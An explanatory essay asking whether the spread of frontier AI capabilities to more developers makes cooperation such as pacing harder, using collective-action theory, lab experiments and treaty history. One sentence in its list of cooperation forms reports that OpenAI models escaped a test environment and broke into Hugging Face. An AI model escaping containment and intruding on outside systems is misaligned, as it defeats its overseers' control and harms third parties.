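# Does the spread of AI capabilities to more developers make cooperation harder?

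## What is the worry about a growing number of frontier developers?

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI model is among the most capable at the time. There are few of them, mostly American or Chinese companies, and people who plan for cooperation on advanced AI have generally had those companies and their two governments in mind. But other developers reach the same level some months later, a spread called capability diffusion. As more developers become able to build or run dangerous systems, an agreement to slow, test or restrain those systems has to cover more of them. The worry is that cooperation that looks possible among five companies and two governments may not be possible among dozens of developers.

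### Kimi K3 and the pacing letter

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. In its launch post (Kimi, 2026), the company admitted that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI then offered, but the gap was small on some tests. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for Sol, and that it beat both on SWE Marathon, another coding test.

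Moonshot compiled that comparison itself and ran K3 at maximum effort. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter author thezvi expects the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He puts it at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his median guess. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, largely agrees. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, he rates K3 level with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026 on coding tasks that a model works through by itself. Moonshot is therefore a near-frontier developer, meaning that its best model matches what the frontier could do some months earlier. Here the gap is about four to six months. This gap is Moonshot's lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a particular follower reaching it.

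K3 was less of a leap than some of the reaction to it suggested. Its overall capability score falls exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, according to a preliminary and unofficial calculation that thezvi cites. This matters more for the number of frontier developers than a surprise would have, because a steady trend is likely to produce more releases like K3.

Moonshot, a company of 300 people, achieved this result without outspending its competitors. Its weak point was compute, the computing work and chips used to train and run AI models. Within days of the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot made up some of the shortfall through algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, and claims an improvement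 of about 2.5 times over its previous generation, K2. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, probably helped too. thezvi suspects that those outputs came mainly from Fable, but neither he nor Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind whom The Decoder quotes, thinks distillation can account for the whole result.

On 27 July Moonshot published the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine what it does. This makes K3 an "open-weights" model, which anyone with enough hardware can run and alter. The hardware requirement is substantial, since the files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more accelerator chips. Still, any organisation with that equipment can now download, modify and further train K3 (Lv, 2026), and Moonshot has no practical way to take the copies back.

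The next day more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In the full text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

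K3 complicates that request in two ways. First, if the tools existed and the leading American companies used them to pause development for six months, Moonshot would catch up, or nearly so, if it kept up its pace. This estimate is rough, because a follower that learns from the leaders' outputs may slow down when they do, but it helps explain why the economist Christian Catalini replied to the letter, in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Second, K3's weights are public, so even if Moonshot joined a pacing agreement tomorrow, everyone who had downloaded them would still have a model about as capable as the leaders' best of early 2026 and would be free to develop it further.

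### What there is to cooperate on

Cooperation on advanced AI takes several forms, and they ask very different things of a developer.

- Pacing asks the most. A developer gives up progress that a competitor may then make in its place.
- Withholding dangerous models means keeping a system from the public, or limiting who may use it. The US government forced something like this on Anthropic in 2026, when Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for three weeks. Hindustan Times reports that the episode led many companies to try open-weight alternatives, so part of the demand simply moved to other suppliers.
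- Common safety standards commit developers to the same tests and safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has floated an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body that reviews models before launch.
- Sharing safety findings and incident reports costs least. Its value was plain in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and gone to the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, recounts.

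*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that each had at some point promised to stop development if its models became too dangerous to handle. Each promise applied only to the company that made it, whatever the other two did. The pacing letter's supporters instead want a limit that binds every developer at once.

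Either firms or states can agree on such rules among themselves, and the number of parties differs greatly between the two. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, has outlined a version for firms in which a consortium of American companies, with a narrow antitrust exemption, would share safety and security practices, fund independent testing and monitoring, set standards and enforce coordinated delays. Every company that matters would have to join. Hammond refers to "the handful of key actors" and leaves China for later because he thinks the Americans must first solve the problem among themselves.

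A government, by contrast, can bind every company on its territory. If all the newcomers are American or Chinese, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would still need only two parties, even if it covered dozens of developers. Open weights weaken this argument because copies leave the country, though governments may have some control over that too. Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source the day after K3's launch, according to The Wire China (2026), while Hindustan Times mentions talk that Beijing might restrict foreigners' downloads of Chinese models.

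Negotiations between the United States and China have been difficult even with only two parties. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present, because the United States can regulate its own industry and sees no reason to bind itself internationally, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The two have taken only modest steps. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation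 and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Having few parties is therefore not sufficient for cooperation, though this does not show whether it is necessary or merely helpful.

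### The argument in premises

Much of the public discussion in 2026 did not concern numbers at all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position by way of a standard puzzle in game theory: AI may be safer if everybody slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That predicament needs only two players. It would exist if Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI developers in the world. The worry about a growing field is a further claim, and it rests on these premises:

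1. Restraint in developing advanced AI is a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it. Each developer is therefore tempted to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the benefit while leaving the cost to others.
2. Existing plans for cooperation assume a few parties: the leading companies, the United States and China.
3. Diffusion is adding developers at the frontier or within months of it.
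4. Added parties make an agreement harder to reach, because their interests differ.
5. Added parties make it harder to watch, because there are more places where someone could break it unseen.
6. Added parties make it harder to keep, because each is another possible defector and another reason for the rest to doubt that restraint will last.
7. An agreement that leaves out a capable developer loses much of its value.

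If all seven hold, the spread of capabilities makes cooperation on advanced AI harder. They are not equally secure.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the companies currently face a prisoner's dilemma. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he argues that the danger has grown so great that stopping is rational for a single laboratory, and that its stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Irving grants that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. If he is right, a new developer that understands the danger has its own reasons for restraint, and the number of developers matters less than how dangerous they believe the situation is.

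The proposals themselves, including Hammond's, support the second premise well. K3 supports the third, as do two other models. Three days after K3, Alibaba previewed a model that it ranked second only to Fable. In June, Z.ai had released one that Hindustan Times rates above anything Google then offered for tasks such as creating software. Both companies, like Moonshot, are Chinese, so these models add to the number of companies but not countries. This is consistent with Chatham House's finding that the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

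Moonshot also shows how developers' interests can differ. Ball attributes part of the Chinese preference for open weights to a shortage of computing capacity for serving customers. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would deprive Moonshot of a way to reach users that Anthropic, which sells access to its models, does not use. Bringing Moonshot into such an agreement would mean either compensating it for that loss or writing a weaker rule. Open weights also make monitoring harder. Regulators already depend largely on what developers choose to report, according to Chatham House, and nobody reports on behalf of the unknown people who have downloaded a model.

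Simple arithmetic illustrates the sixth premise. Suppose that each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, that the parties decide independently, and that a single breach ruins the agreement. It then survives about 77 per cent of the time with five parties and about 36 per cent with twenty. These results depend heavily on the last two assumptions. Real developers react to one another, so one company's compliance can encourage the others to comply, and many agreements survive a breach. The best-known argument that small groups cooperate more easily, the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups, relies instead on who gains enough from a public good to provide it.

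The last premise probably depends most on the kind of cooperation. Six companies can still learn from one another's incident reports if a seventh doesn't take part. But if they pause development while the seventh continues, the pause may only change which company leads.

People who accept every step of this argument conclude that diffusion defeats deals among small groups. The closest view in the summer's debate was the fear, which Axios found among American companies and policymakers, that open-weight models are pushing advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control. Ball thinks the leaders still matter most. In his view, the United States and China are enough to begin with, and a commitment by those two would sway other countries. Diffusion could also help cooperation, since developers have less reason to race for a lead that nobody can hold for long. Few people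 openly argued for that view in July 2026. The letter for open weights that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed that month came closest, but The Next Web describes it as a defence of openness as a path to safety, and openness could make the world safer without developers agreeing on anything.

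## Why did Olson think small groups cooperate more easily?

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a shared interest does not by itself lead people to act together, contrary to a common assumption in the political science of his day. He compared people with a shared interest to firms in a competitive market. Every firm would gain from a higher price, but each earns most by selling as much as it can, and together they drive the price down. A firm that cut its output alone would lose sales without noticeably raising the price. It would also have little reason to pay for a campaign for a protective tariff, because it would benefit just as much if its competitors paid.

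The tariff is therefore a public good for the industry. Olson points out that no major modern state has supported itself through donations, despite its citizens' patriotism. He concludes that a large group will not provide itself with a public good unless someone compels the members to contribute or rewards them individually for doing so. Small groups sometimes provide one without compulsion or individual rewards. The philosopher David Hume had already observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Olson tried to explain the difference.

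### When one member pays for everyone

Suppose every developer in a group would benefit from safety testing. An amount T of testing has a total value V_g to the group and a total cost C. Member i receives a fraction F_i of the group's benefit. If that member pays for all the testing, it gains F_i × V_g and spends C.

An extra unit of testing raises the group's benefit by dV_g/dT and the cost by dC/dT. The member receives only its own fraction of the extra benefit, so it stops buying when

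F_i (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

This equation gives the amount that the member would buy if it bought any. It will buy some only if its own benefit exceeds the whole bill, which means that

F_i > C/V_g

Suppose a measure costs 15, is worth 100 to the whole group and comes in one size only, so that C/V_g is 0.15. With five equal members, each has a fraction of 0.2 and gains 20, so any of them would be better off paying the full 15 than going without. With ten members, each gains 10 and none would pay alone, even though the group would gain 85 after costs. A member would still pay alone in a group of six, where each gains about 16.7, but not in a group of seven, where each gains about 14.3.

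A larger group can still provide the measure if its members benefit unequally. If one of the ten members gets 20 of the 100 and the other nine divide the rest, the large member will pay and the others will benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A field with one dominant developer might therefore provide more of a public good than an evenly matched field of the same size.

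But even a willing member buys too little. The group would do best if buying continued until an extra unit brought the group only as much as it cost. A member who gets a fifth of the benefit stops when an extra unit would still bring the group five times its cost, and a member who gets a tenth stops at ten times. Olson therefore concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

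He sorts groups into three types:

- A privileged group has at least one member who would gain from providing the good even at its full cost. The group of five is privileged.
- An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether the others are contributing. It may or may not obtain the good, and it cannot do so without some coordination.
- A latent group is so large that nobody notices or reacts when one member fails to contribute. It provides nothing without "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on what each member does.

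The group of ten is intermediate if its members can tell who has contributed, and latent if they can't. A privileged group can also fail for a while, because each member may wait for another to contribute. Olson doubted that all the members would keep making that mistake forever.

### Shares, visibility and organising costs

Three things in this argument get worse as a group grows. The first is each member's share of the benefit, which falls from 20 to 10 in the example. The second is the chance that a few members would gain enough to pay for the good between them. Olson lists this separately, though it follows from the smaller shares.

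Olson also thought that a single member's behaviour is more noticeable in a small group. When someone stops paying into a small organisation, everyone else's costs rise noticeably, and they may stop paying too. A member who foresees this has a reason to keep paying. In a large organisation, the others barely notice the difference, so the member doesn't have to worry about how they will react. Olson accepted that visibility also depends on information, and that a group could publicise who had contributed. But apart from improving information, he knew of little that any group had done to make contributions more noticeable.

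When no single member will pay for the good alone, the group faces organising costs. Its members have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and usually set up and staff an organisation. The total cost rises with the number of members, although the cost per member need not. Much of it falls due before the group has obtained any of the good, which makes it harder to start. A group that already has an organisation for some other purpose has already met part of this cost.

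The three reasons do not always apply together. Twenty developers with an established trade association and compulsory incident reports would each get a small share of the benefit, but they could watch one another fairly well and would already have somewhere to negotiate.

### Benefits that do not shrink

Each member's gain falls from 20 to 10 only because the members divide a fixed total of 100. Many public goods are instead non-rival, which means that one member's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If a published safety technique is worth 20 to every developer, then ten developers gain 200 in total. Each still has a reason to pay the 15 alone, and would even if there were fifty developers.

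Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used this point to dispute the claim that larger groups provide a smaller total amount of a good. Olson had distinguished "inclusive" goods, whose supply expands to serve new members, from "exclusive" ones such as a cartel's high price, where one firm's extra sales reduce another's. Chamberlin found that as groups grow, the amount provided falls for exclusive goods but rises for inclusive ones.

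The rise comes from an income effect. When others provide some of the good, a member saves money and will normally spend part of the saving on more of the same good. It cuts its own contribution by less than the others have added, so the total goes up. Olson's book left this effect out. With exclusive goods, crowding works in the other direction, because each newcomer reduces what existing members get.

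Olson had noticed a version of the problem. In a footnote he imagines a good so cheap that any member of a tiny group would pay for it, then lets millions of people join at no extra cost, and the original member still pays. He dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial" and added that the enlarged group would get only a minute fraction of the amount it ought to have. The second remark is right despite Chamberlin's objection. If each of ten developers values an extra unit at 20, a developer acting alone stops buying when the next unit costs more than 20, even though that unit would be worth 200 to the group. But the case hardly looks trivial for AI, because a published safety method or a lower risk of catastrophe benefits an eleventh developer without taking anything from the other ten.

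Esteban and Ray (2001) showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that small groups need not have an advantage even when members have to divide the benefit. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The result depends on how quickly extra effort becomes harder to spare as a person does more. They attribute to Olson the simplest assumption, that every extra hour is as hard to spare as the last. Usually a tenth hour of work is harder to spare than the first, which helps a large group because it can spread the work across more people.

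Suppose a member's cost grows with the square of its effort. Doubling the group then halves each member's share of a fully private prize, so each member puts in half the effort and the group's total effort stays the same. If costs rise more steeply than the square, or if some of the prize is public, the larger group becomes more likely to win. The model guarantees Olson's result for groups of every size only when the prize is entirely private and each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last. Esteban and Ray add that when the prize is private, each member ends up worse off in a larger group even if the group wins more often, so members might still prefer to keep newcomers out.

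This model fits rival lobbies better than it fits an agreement among AI developers, who would have to cooperate with their competitors. It also leaves out the members who make a group privileged, those who would pay for everything themselves. But the point about rising costs applies to some joint projects. A developer can lend its first few engineers to a shared testing body more easily than its hundredth, so many developers could staff such a body more cheaply than a few could.

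### How many members have to act

In the group of ten, where each member gains 10, two members who split the cost of 15 pay 7.50 each and come out 2.50 ahead. Those two are a k-group, the smallest subset whose members gain by providing the good themselves even if nobody else helps. Thomas Schelling and Russell Hardin developed the idea. Duncan Snidal applied it to international relations, arguing that a few large states together could sustain cooperation that other scholars thought required a single dominant power.

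A privileged group is one in which k, the smallest number of members who would come out ahead by covering the whole cost themselves, is 1. If 100 members divide a benefit of 100, each gains 1, so it takes 16 of them to come out ahead on a cost of 15. If the good is non-rival and each member gains 10 regardless of group size, k stays at 2 however many people join. Fifty developers could therefore be better placed to cooperate than ten if two of the fifty have enough at stake. The amount a group's most interested members stand to gain is a better predictor of whether the group will act than its size.

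A small k makes provision possible but doesn't guarantee it. If k is 2 in a group of ten, 45 different pairs could do the job, and each member would rather leave it to a pair that doesn't include them. The idea also depends on outsiders being unable to undo what the k-group provides. If one developer could make a pause worthless by continuing to race, k would equal the size of the entire group.

### Repeated dealings

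So far each member has made one decision, but parties that expect to meet again can also punish each other for breaking an agreement. Economists usually study this with a price cartel. Suppose n equal firms agree to keep their price high and divide a profit of 100 in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one period. The others then slash their prices, and nobody makes a profit again.

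Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. In a cartel of five, a cheat gains an extra 80 now and gives up 20 in every later period. Those lost profits are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which comes to 80 when δ is 0.8. For any number of firms, staying in the cartel is worth (100/n)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 100, so cooperation holds if

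δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, because each member of a bigger cartel has less to lose from a collapse and more to take from the others.

A "period" in this model is the time the others need to notice a breach and respond, so visibility matters here too. Suppose the firms' discount factor is 0.98 per month. If they detect cheating within a month, a cartel of five holds comfortably. If detection takes a year, the discount factor per period falls to 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 0.78, and the cartel fails. A cartel of two would still hold with that delay.

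The threshold climbs with n because the cheat captures business that the others have given up. With a non-rival good, the threshold falls as the group grows. Suppose each member can pay 15 per period for a contribution worth 10 to every member, including itself. A member who skips a payment saves 15 and loses 10, so it gains 5 whatever the group's size. If the others respond by ending the arrangement, it loses 5 in every later period in a group of two, but 85 in a group of ten. The discount factor needed to keep everyone contributing therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.06.

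But the threat may not be believable. If one of the ten cheats, the other nine could carry on without it and still gain 75 each per period. They would have to give up that gain to punish the cheater for taking 5.

AI agreements could resemble either case. A developer that keeps training while its competitors pause may take their customers, as a firm that cheats on a cartel does. But if developers agree to share safety findings, one that reads the others' findings and withholds its own only saves itself some effort.

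### Oye's three reasons

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why cooperation between states gets harder as their number rises, one of which is that cheating becomes harder to punish. Two states can use tit-for-tat, answering cooperation with cooperation and a breach with a breach, and the retaliation hurts only the state that cheated. With twenty states, retaliation may hurt all of them and set off further breaches. Oye's example is the alliance system of 1914, in which retaliating against one member meant retaliating against its whole alliance.

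He also argues that larger groups find it harder to reach a bargain, because someone has to establish which parties matter, learn what each wants and find terms that suit them. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while the larger group of states in the 1914 crisis did not. The comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, since the two crises differed in much besides the number of states, including the presence of nuclear weapons.

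His remaining reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain a party that will not or cannot keep its word. One government may care little about the future, another may be too weak at home to carry out what it promised, and a third may misread its partners' behaviour. Oye compares this to the fear that nuclear deterrence becomes less reliable as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. The cartel model leaves out this problem because it assumes that every firm is equally patient. If firms with equal shares differ in patience, the cartel's stability depends on its least patient member, and a firm that joins later may well be less patient than any of the founders.

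### Which mechanisms survive the objections

Of Olson's reasons, organising costs are the least affected by these objections. Chamberlin's model and Esteban and Ray's model both let each member decide separately how much to contribute, so neither objection applies to the cost of negotiating a joint commitment. That cost depends on the number of negotiating parties, however, and a government that negotiates on behalf of twenty companies counts as one party. Oye's worry about unreliable members also still applies, and the growth of the AI field makes it more pressing.

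Visibility explains less about why larger groups fail to cooperate than it first appears to. Olson's formula leaves it out, and Chamberlin observes that the formal analysis assumes every member knows what all the others have done. A larger group gives monitors more to watch, but good monitoring of ten developers could still catch more than poor monitoring of three. The rising threshold in the cartel model holds where a cheat can take what the others have given up, so it is a better guide to pauses than to shared research.

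Olson's simplest argument, that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, is also his weakest. It explains why a larger group provides less only when members have to divide the benefit. Even then, a larger group can provide more if each extra unit of effort is much harder for a member than the last. For non-rival goods, the argument supports the narrower claim that, as a group grows, what it provides falls further short of what would be best for it.

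## Does evidence from outside AI show that larger groups cooperate less?

Economists test ideas like Olson's by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the problem. They can change a group's size while keeping its other features the same, which is rarely possible with real treaties. But the sums at stake are small and the players are usually students, so the history of actual agreements matters too.

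### Contributing to a shared account

In the standard public-good experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays only its owner, while a token in the group account pays a smaller amount to every member, including the contributor. The marginal per capita return is that smaller amount as a fraction of what the token would have earned in the private account.

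Suppose a token is worth one cent in the private account and the return is 0.30. If a member of a group of ten contributes the token, that member gets back 0.3 cents and so loses 0.7, but the group receives 3 cents in total. A member who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) used this set-up to separate the effect of group size from the effect of each member's benefit. If each token produces 3 cents for the group to divide, each member's return is 0.75 cents in a group of four and 0.30 cents in a group of ten. This is Olson's case of a fixed benefit, and the larger groups free-rode more. But when the return stayed the same, as it would with a non-rival good, the groups of ten gave at least as much as the groups of four.

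*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the test to larger groups, of 40 and 100 people. Most of the players were students in economics classes who made one decision every few days for ten rounds and earned up to three extra points on their course grade. Many of these students were studying other subjects. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

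Absences may explain part of the gap at 0.30. Students who missed a round automatically gave nothing, and up to 60 per cent of those in groups of four missed the later rounds, compared with 35 to 45 per cent in groups of 100. But three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting gave more than the groups of 40 that played for grades, so absences are unlikely to explain all of it.

A larger group might give more because, as Isaac and colleagues point out, it has more to gain. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation earns each member of a group of four only 10 cents more per round than no cooperation, but it earns each member of a group of 100 $14.50 more. A contributor in the larger group also needs less from each of the others to break even. For every token a member gives, the others must give an average of about 0.78 each in the group of four, but only about 0.02 each in the group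 of 100.

Olson, however, was mainly concerned with large groups in which each contribution makes almost no difference to anyone. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell over successive rounds. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues studied such low returns more fully in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* by linking four German laboratories over the internet. Players received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version of the game. The table shows the share of their money they contributed.

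| Group size | Return | Average over ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 22.8% | 7.7% |

Weimann and colleagues found that all four kinds of large group contributed to a public good even when each contribution had almost no effect, which a strict reading of Olson would not predict. But their figures don't fully support their conclusion that large groups can provide a public good as well as small ones. Three of the four kinds gave significantly less than the groups of eight. The fourth, groups of 100 with a return of 0.04, gave an amount statistically indistinguishable from what the groups of eight gave, though with so few groups the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

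The return also mattered more than the number of people. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly doubled contributions in groups of 60, while going from 60 members to 100 added only two or three percentage points. Weimann and colleagues think people contribute when they can easily see that cooperation pays. They measure this by the gap between the return and 1/N, the return at which a group of N members only breaks even. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 contributed 13.4 per cent, and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06, which have the same gap of 0.01, contributed 12.0 per cent.

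Every group would have done best if all its members had contributed everything, but by the last round even the groups of eight were giving only about an eighth of their money. The evidence that adding members did little harm therefore comes mostly from groups that were already cooperating poorly.

### Sellers who could keep prices high

Developers who compete for customers may have more in common with the members of a cartel. In a Cournot experiment, each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so each firm is tempted to undercut a cartel by producing more. Researchers usually compare output with the Nash level, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own production. Output below that level is a sign of collusion.

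In market experiments, firms collude less when there are more of them. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce at the Nash level and markets with four or five were never collusive. Practice doesn't seem to remove the difference. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, two-firm markets slowly became more collusive, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive.

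Earlier studies had left it unclear whether three firms collude more than four. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined a statistical review of past experiments with two of their own, involving 368 participants. They found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and fell again when it rose from three to four.

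Larger groups may find it harder to coordinate, but adding a firm to a Cournot market also changes what each firm gains by colluding and by cheating, which could explain these results too. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their ordinary markets, pairs produced 1.02 times the Nash level and groups of four 1.30 times. The smaller markets were again less competitive, though even the pairs did not collude on average.

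The experimenters then altered the market so that a firm's price depended on its competitors' average output instead of their total output. This kept the rewards for colluding and cheating the same for two, three and four firms. Output was 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the Nash level, respectively, and neither output nor profits differed significantly with the number of firms. The labels on the options affected behaviour more than the number of firms did.

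Individual choices still varied with group size. In the altered markets, players in pairs made a collusive choice in 5.8 of the 20 rounds on average, compared with 3.0 for players in groups of four. Pairs also made more very competitive choices, so the averages were the same.

This result identifies incentives as the main cause, but new competitors can still make cooperation harder. The altered market holds incentives constant by reducing each competitor's effect on prices as their number grows, and in most real markets a newcomer doesn't weaken the others' effect. If another AI developer increases what a company can gain by breaking a pause, the ordinary Cournot markets are the better guide. Hanaki and Masiliūnas also cite earlier work in which small groups have an advantage when one person's low effort lowers everyone's reward. A pause that one developer could spoil has a similar structure.

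### What talking changes

Most of these sellers had to collude tacitly, that is, without discussing it. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied Bertrand markets, where firms choose prices instead of quantities, and compared those where firms could talk to each other with those where they couldn't. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, but most in medium-sized markets. One likely reason is that two firms can often collude without talking, so they gain less from it, while a large group struggles to collude even when it can talk.

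A group too large to cooperate without communicating may therefore cooperate if its members can talk. This makes the narrow antitrust exemption that Hammond proposed for American AI companies more important as their number grows. Antitrust law restricts talks between competitors because talking helps them raise prices, but talking could also help them agree on safety tests.

### Treaties that countries can leave

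Experimental groups last an hour or a few weeks, and the experimenter decides who is in them, whereas states choose whether to join a treaty and can usually leave it. The economist Scott Barrett studied that choice in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs the country q²/2. Each extra unit then costs about q, so a country acting alone stops at 1 unit. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so in a treaty of four, each cuts 4 units at a cost of 8.

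A country that leaves a four-member treaty and cuts only 1 unit saves 7.5. Its own cut falls by 3 units, and the three remaining members each cut 3 units instead of 4 because they now consider the benefits to three countries instead of four. The country that left therefore loses benefits worth 6, for a net gain of 1.5. In a treaty of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so no member gains by leaving. No treaty with more than three members holds, however many countries there are.

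With five countries in the world, a treaty of three raises the total cut from 5 units to 11, while 25 would be best for everyone. With 100 countries, a treaty of three raises the total from 100 to 106, while 10,000 would be best. Under other assumptions, Barrett found that many countries might join, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. Many countries signing a treaty can therefore be a sign that it requires little of them.

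In this model, when a member leaves, the others can respond only by cutting less themselves, and they cannot pay outsiders to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did better partly because its members had stronger penalties and could offer money.

### Few producers of CFCs

About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it now has 198 parties. It began by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. A few industrial countries made most CFCs, and one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The protocol's designers cared more about covering the market than about the number of countries, so it needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, but those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption.

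The countries were also what Olson called a privileged group, because one of them, the United States, had enough at stake to act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country followed.

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries financial reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs. These measures mattered because production was spreading. After the rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs in 1996, China and India were the largest remaining producers, and the fund paid both to close their plants. The small number of early producers made the agreement easier to start, but trade restrictions and payments brought in the later ones.

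### A suppliers' group that had to grow

The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common conditions for exports that could help a country build nuclear weapons. Seven suppliers began meeting in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. The group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978, 26 when it met in 1991 and 48 from 2013. It grew because more countries could make the relevant equipment, and an exporter outside the group could sell what the members refused to.

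The Nuclear Suppliers Group was still able to act after it grew. It held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, when it was smaller, and it extended its controls in 1992 after inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme. Shared alarm seems to have mattered more than the number of members. But the group decides by consensus, so every new member gained a veto, and India's application to join has been stuck since 2016, largely because of Chinese opposition.

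The group also never covered every source. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan was not a member, and neither were some of the countries where the network's suppliers worked. The controls raised the cost of a weapons programme and slowed some buyers, but they didn't stop the supply.

### How far AI developers resemble these groups

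The experiments suggest that adding developers does little harm to cooperation by itself if each developer still gains as much from cooperating and no more from cheating. Sharing a safety technique comes close to meeting that condition, but a pause probably does not, because a developer that breaks it can win customers. The market experiments therefore give more reason to worry about a growing number of developers than the public-good experiments do.

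AI developers have far more at stake than players in laboratory games, who lose a few cents by contributing. A developer that pauses may lose its business. But if a leading developer or government came to see the possible harm from AI as the United States saw the loss of the ozone layer, it might accept large costs without waiting for others. The comparison is limited because CFC producers could develop substitutes to sell, while a company that stops training more capable models may have nothing comparable to offer.

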